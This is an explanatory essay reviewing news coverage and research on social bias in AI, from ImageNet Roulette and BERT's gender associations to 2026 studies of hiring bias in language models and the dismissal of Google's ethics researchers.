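That helps to explain what happened to Tabong Kima, the young man whose smiling photo came back labelled "wrongdoer". His result shows that "wrongdoer" was among the categories, and that a network trained on them would apply it to a man based on a selfie. That was enough for Crawford and Paglen's purpose, since they objected to the category's existence, not to how often the network used it. The result does not show that the site gave this label to Black men more often than to others. To find that out, somebody would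 have had to upload many photos of people from different groups and compare the results, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done with commercial services. Metz's article reported individual cases.

Hardly anyone used ImageNet in this way. Most systems trained on it learned from a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition, and only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A network trained on the subset could not have labeled Kima a "wrongdoer" because that was not one of its categories. Some people who saw the results of Crawford and Paglen's system on social media probably thought it was typical.

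The objection is good but has limits. The full collection had been available to researchers for years, and some developers trained on all of its roughly 21,000 categories. Google researchers did so in 2020 for the Vision Transformer, an influential image model. Developers usually replace the last layer of such a network before using it for a new task, which removes the insulting labels. But they keep the earlier layers, which were trained partly to tell "wrongdoers" from other people. ImageNet Roulette could not show how much this affects the network's later behaviour.

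### The clean-up of ImageNet

The ImageNet team was already working on the problem when the site became popular. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang et al., 2020) describes the work. The team sorted the 2,832 categories in the person branch by the harm they could do. Some were offensive in themselves, such as slurs. Others, such as words for a person's religion or sexual orientation, were sensitive, meaning they could offend when wrongly applied. The two groups made up 1,593 categories, or 56 percent of the branch.

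In September 2019, three days before Metz's article appeared, the team announced that it would remove those categories and their 600,040 images, about half of all the images in the person branch.

Yang and colleagues then had workers rate each of the remaining 1,239 categories from 1 to 5 by how easily it called an image to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more. By the team's standards, about 94 percent of the original person categories were therefore either potentially offensive or hard to recognise in a photo. This result largely supports Crawford and Paglen's point about the labels, though not necessarily their demonstration.

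For the remaining categories, the team proposed to balance sex, skin colour and age by leaving out some images of overrepresented groups. This discarding approach avoids collecting photos of more people.

None of this dealt with consent, because people also appear in pictures of other things. In a later study of the 1,000-category subset, Yang and colleagues found at least one face in 17 percent of the images, although only three of the categories are about people. Some faces belonged to people who happened to be holding a fish or standing behind a bicycle. The team blurred all 562,626 faces, and networks trained on the blurred images recognised objects almost as accurately as those trained on the originals.

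## November 2019: gender associations in BERT

BERT, the subject of Metz's November article, stored any associations it had learned about men and women from its training data across hundreds of millions of weights. Researchers had to feed in sentences and study the output probabilities to find these associations. They had no list to edit, unlike the ImageNet team, which could delete insulting labels because they were written down as categories.

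### Claims and voices

By then Google was using BERT in its search engine for queries such as "Do estheticians stand a lot at work?" Metz warned that BERT could be picking up biases the way a child mimics a parent's bad behaviour. He wrote that BERT and similar systems were more likely to link computer programming with men and "generally don't give women enough credit".

His main source was Robert Munro, a computational linguist who was researching a book on AI. Munro had fed BERT 100 English words, including "jewelry", "baby", "horses" and "money", and it associated every word except "mom" more strongly with men than with women. He had also found that the language services Google and Amazon sell to other businesses both recognised "his" as a pronoun but not "hers".

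Amazon corrected the error after Munro pointed it out, and told the newspaper that it invested in testing and in diverse training data. Google said it was working on a fix and called reducing bias "a top priority". Neither company's printed reply addressed the 99 words. Google executives had said that they tested the new search engine extensively to remove bias, but Metz did not report the results.

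John Bohannon, director of science at the San Francisco start-up Primer, described a different fault. His engineers had used BERT to build a tool that judges whether headlines and tweets are positive or negative. Businesses use the tool to guide decisions such as stock trades. It almost always marked text containing the word "Trump" as negative, however flattering the text was. Unlike the link between "programmer" and "he", this is plainly an error, because the correct label for a flattering headline is positive. The tool probably learned a shortcut, as Clarifai's pornography filter did. If most of the training examples that mentioned Trump were negative, the name alone would have predicted the label well. Metz did not report how the tool handled other politicians, so the case is weak evidence of a political leaning.

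"We found an obvious bias," Bohannon said. "But how many others are in there?" Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Metz that even the people who build such systems don't understand how they behave. Primer's chief executive, Sean Gourley, predicted that companies would pay specialists to audit their algorithms, and called this "probably a billion-dollar industry".

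In flyingpenguin's *Ironically NYT Reveals Own Bias in Story About Risks of AI Bias*, a blogger complained that Metz, a white man, had chosen another white man as his main source, one still researching his book, when women and Black researchers had been publishing on bias for years. The post suggested Joy Buolamwini, among others, and asked why Metz had not credited the person who exposed the Google Photos error.

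The complaint is partly fair. Of the four people Metz quoted by name, only Bender is a woman, and she got one sentence. He also relied on a Carnegie Mellon paper without naming any of its five authors. But the post doesn't mention Bender or that paper, and Buolamwini's best-known research was on faces, not language. Munro also had something new to report, which had already led Amazon to fix a product.

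### The Carnegie Mellon test

The paper, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019), uses the task BERT was trained on, predicting missing words. Given "he is a programmer" with the first word blanked out, BERT gives a probability for every word that might fill the gap, including "he" and "she".

Comparing those two probabilities directly could mislead, because BERT might favour "he" in any sentence of this shape. Kurita and colleagues therefore blanked out "programmer" too, and recorded how likely each pronoun was in "___ is a ___". They called this the prior. The association between a pronoun and a word is then:

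association = log(*p*_target / *p*_prior)

Here *p*_target is the pronoun's probability when the word is visible, and *p*_prior is its probability when the word is hidden. The log probability bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". A positive score means the word is more strongly associated with "he".

Some invented numbers illustrate the correction. Suppose that in "___ is a programmer" BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.15, so "he" is four times as likely. With the job left out, in "___ is a ___", it gives "he" 0.45 and "she" 0.15, so "he" is already three times as likely.

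association for "he" = log(0.60 / 0.45) = 0.29

association for "she" = log(0.15 / 0.15) = 0

The score is 0.29, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.33, so most of the fourfold preference was unrelated to programming. The correction can also reverse the result. If the probabilities with "nurse" were 0.30 for "he" and 0.20 for "she", "he" would still be more likely, but the score would be about −0.69, because "nurse" lowers the probability of "he" and raises that of "she".

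Kurita and colleagues applied the score to four lists of words. They took the job titles in the 1,000 best-paid entries from public salary records for Montgomery County, Maryland, and 88.5 percent of them leaned male. So did 84.0 percent of a long list of technology skills. But 80.0 percent of adjectives for good character traits and 78.9 percent of those for bad ones also leaned male.

The last two figures complicate Metz's line about credit, because by this measure BERT associated negative adjectives, as well as positive ones, mostly with men. If about 80 percent of adjectives lean male whatever they mean, the 88.5 percent for well-paid jobs should be compared with 80 percent, not 50, and is only about nine points higher. The study gives no figure for badly paid jobs, which would have shown whether pay had anything to do with the difference.

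The paper uses "programmer" as its running example of the calculation, but the published percentages are for whole lists. Metz's statement about programmers is plausible, though the more general finding is that BERT defaulted to "he" for a person.

Kurita and colleagues also looked for practical consequences. They tested a program, built on BERT, that reads a passage and decides which of two named people, if either, a pronoun refers to. The training data had equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Even so, the program was slightly more likely to match female pronouns to neither person, giving that answer an average probability of 13.9 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for male pronouns. This tendency was somewhat stronger when the topic leaned male, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

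### "His", "her" and "hers"

Munro's test was probably narrower than Metz described, though its result of 99 words out of 100 sounds like stronger evidence than any of this. A year later Munro, using the surname Monarch, published a full study with Alex Morrison of Amazon Web Services. The study includes all six words that Metz quoted, as well as "mom", so the test in the newspaper was most likely an early version of it.

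Monarch and Morrison (2020), in *Detecting Independent Pronoun Bias with Partially-Synthetic Data Generation*, began with more than 50 sentences about ownership, such as "the car is hers". They blanked out "car" and used BERT to generate other things that a person might own. After dropping words that made the sentences ungrammatical, they had 104 left. They put each word back into the sentences, blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "his", "hers" and "theirs". "His" was the most probable for 103 of the 104 words. BERT had generated "land" only in sentences with "hers" or "theirs", yet it still completed "the land is ___" with "his".

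This comparison used the raw probabilities without subtracting a prior. If BERT prefers "his" at the end of almost any such sentence, almost every noun will lean male. The results for the 103 words may therefore reflect that single preference rather than 103 separate stereotypes about things like horses or money.

Part of that preference comes from English grammar. English uses "his" in both "his car" and "the car is his", but has separate feminine forms in "her car" and "the car is hers". "His" is therefore far more common than "hers" in the text a system learns from, even if the text is about men and women equally. "He" and "she" don't have this problem, which makes the Carnegie Mellon comparison the cleaner test of gender. Readers of the language blog languagehat made the same point when discussing Metz's article under the post *A.I.: “Hers” Isn’t a Pronoun*. One of them added that the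 commercial services had also failed to recognise "mine", so the fault was not purely about gender.

Those services were parsers, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. They learn from sentences that people have labelled by hand. Munro explains the error in *UD English Pronouns*, the Universal Dependencies page for a dataset he made to correct it. In October 2019, "hers" occurred only three times in all the project's standard English data, and masculine pronouns were four times as common as feminine ones. None of the three was in the portions developers use for testing, so a parser could get "hers" wrong every time without losing points on the usual tests. Monarch and Morrison found that parsers from 20 years earlier had made the same mistake. A small amount of new data fixed it, because "hers" has only one meaning.

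One of the faulty services was Amazon Comprehend. According to the LinkedIn profile that flyingpenguin quoted, Munro had led product work on it in 2016 and 2017. He and Morrison accepted some of the responsibility in their paper. Metz mentioned Munro's old job at Amazon but did not connect it to the error.

The 2020 paper also tested Metz's comparison of BERT to a child who mimics its parents. If one word is four times as common as another in the same contexts, BERT's training should lead it to give the first word four times the probability. Monarch and Morrison counted how often each of their 104 words went with men and with women in BERT's training data, then compared those ratios with its predictions. For 92 of the words, BERT's preference for "his" exceeded the highest ratio in the data by at least three standard errors, which means BERT had amplified the imbalance. The double role of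 "his" probably explains part of the excess, since phrases like "his car" push up the word's probability everywhere. Monarch and Morrison also made this point, noting that a grammatical difference that is not a bias can become one inside a model.

### How far to trust these tests

In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) used US workforce figures to check whether BERT's links between jobs and genders simply reflect who does the jobs. They chose 20 occupations in which almost all workers were women, 20 in which almost all were men, and 20 with a roughly even split. They used the Carnegie Mellon method with five sentence templates and 18 expressions for people, such as "my mother". A positive number in the table means that naming the occupation made BERT more likely to predict a word for a person of that sex.

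| Occupations | Words for women | Words for men |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 | −0.68 |
| Evenly split | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.16 |

The first and last rows broadly match the real workforce. The middle row does not, because mentioning an evenly split occupation made words for women less likely and left words for men almost unchanged. This is the best evidence from the period that BERT's associations between gender and work went beyond real differences in the workforce. The bias was also fairly easy to reduce, as the −0.35 rose to 0.20 after Bartl and colleagues trained BERT further on Wikipedia passages with the sexes swapped.

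The method did not work in German, where the scores were nearly the same for all three groups of occupations. German job titles usually carry a grammatical gender, so the test measured grammatical agreement instead of stereotypes. Dutch marks gender less consistently, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) found a persistent male default in a Dutch version of BERT. Even in sentences like "She is a plumber", the model's internal representation of the job often stayed on the male side.

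The wording of the templates raises a more serious doubt. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) repeated the test of character traits on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. With the original template, "he is" or "she is" plus an adjective, 21 percent of the bad traits leaned male. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 71 percent, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3 percent. RoBERTa is a different model, so this does not refute the 78.9 percent for BERT, but it does show that a figure from a single template is weak evidence. The results for occupations seem more reliable because Bartl and colleagues averaged over five templates.

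Even a stable score might be a poor guide to how biased a model is in use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave seven chat-style models three short tests of gender and occupation, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and exercises for learners of English. The model that looked least biased in the short tests was the least biased in the writing tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results from one writing task mostly didn't match results from the others either, so a company that wants to know whether its story generator is biased apparently has to test the stories it generates.

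### Current models

Researchers have since tested models on more realistic tasks, including hiring, where the results now mostly favour women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real US job advertisements. Each pair of applicants had the same education and work history but different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose men for a phone screening 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of twelve models from 2024 or later, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap, including GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The results for race were similar. The 2023 model favoured names typical of white people, and the later ones either favoured names typical of Black people or showed no gap.

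Two other studies had similar results. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested, taken together, were 14.46 percent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, all five models gave higher average scores to candidates with women's names.

The reason may lie in post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred kinds of answer. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, could study those stages because the Allen Institute for AI publishes every version of its OLMo 3 model and its training data. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. Each stage of post-training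 made the worker more likely to be a woman, and by the end the odds were 3.14 times those of the original model. If the original had written about women half the time, the final version would do so about 76 percent of the time.

Gadhia and colleagues then examined the text from the first of these stages. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7 percent, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The balance of that text therefore cannot explain the shift towards women, and they did not identify what does. Post-training does not fully explain the overrepresentation of women either, since even the original model overrepresented them relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked.

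The old male default is easy to find outside the workplace. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear or a rabbit, whose sex the prompt didn't specify. Across 23,800 stories, the models made the animal male in 40.6 percent and female in 2.2 percent, and in the rest they used "it" or avoided pronouns. When people completed nearly the same story in an earlier survey, 39.9 percent made the animal male and 13.4 percent made it female. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the animal male most often, in 65.2 percent of its stories, well above the older GPT-4o.

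Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they suspected that developers had corrected their models' gender associations for jobs such as doctor and flight attendant, but not for animals such as bears. Their results fit that guess, though they don't prove it. The correction for people is also incomplete. When models rewrote gender-neutral passages in *ProText* (2026), they sometimes added "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, much the same association Metz reported seven years earlier.

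### Gourley's auditors

Part of Gourley's forecast has come true, helped by legislation. New York City has required bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions since July 2023, as Gao and colleagues noted, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires formal assessments. The case against Workday, whose screening software almost every Fortune 500 company uses, gives employers another reason to audit their tools. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

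These rules create paying customers for auditors, but they do not show that auditing has become a billion-dollar business. Much of the public evidence still comes from university researchers, who choose their own questions and publish their answers, while a paid auditor might not do either.

### March 2021: the people who build the systems

In the 2019 article, Metz attributed BERT's biases to old attitudes in books and news stories. He returned to BERT in his March 2021 essay and gave a deeper cause, writing that AI was taking on the biases of the people who build it, nearly all of them men and most of them white.

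The essay opens at a large AI conference in Barcelona five years earlier. Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student, counted six other Black people, all men, among more than 5,500 attendees. On her first night home in California, she wrote on Facebook that she was less worried about machines taking over the world than about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance" in the field. Margaret Mitchell, who later hired Gebru at Google, had estimated that in five years she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women.

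Both had lost their jobs by the time the essay appeared. Gebru, Mitchell, Bender (whom Metz had quoted in 2019) and four other researchers had written a paper on how language systems, including the one behind Google's search engine, can show bias against women and people of colour. Gebru said that a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, and that she threatened to resign unless the company explained why. Google treated this as a resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Mitchell searched her own email for material to support Gebru, and Google later dismissed her, saying that she had broken its security policies and code of conduct.

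This answers much of the complaint about the 2019 article, since Gebru, Mitchell, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji are now the central figures and Metz names the man who exposed the Google Photos error. His argument is harder to assess. Metz still treated the data as a cause, but he attributed its bias to the workforce. At Clarifai, he wrote, the mostly white men who chose the training images had not realised that the images were biased, while Raji found it obvious. That is evidence from only one company. The "hers" error fits the theory reasonably well, because the people who built parsers did not notice for two decades that their tests left out a common feminine pronoun, though a man eventually helped to expose the error.

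The recent hiring studies fit Metz's claim less well. Most of the newer models favour women and many favour Black applicants, which would be surprising if models simply inherited the preferences of a mostly white and male workforce. The OLMo 3 results do support a looser version of his claim, that developers' choices shape a model's assumptions about gender in ways that word counts in the training data would not predict. But those choices may depend more on which faults developers are trying to correct than on who the developers are.
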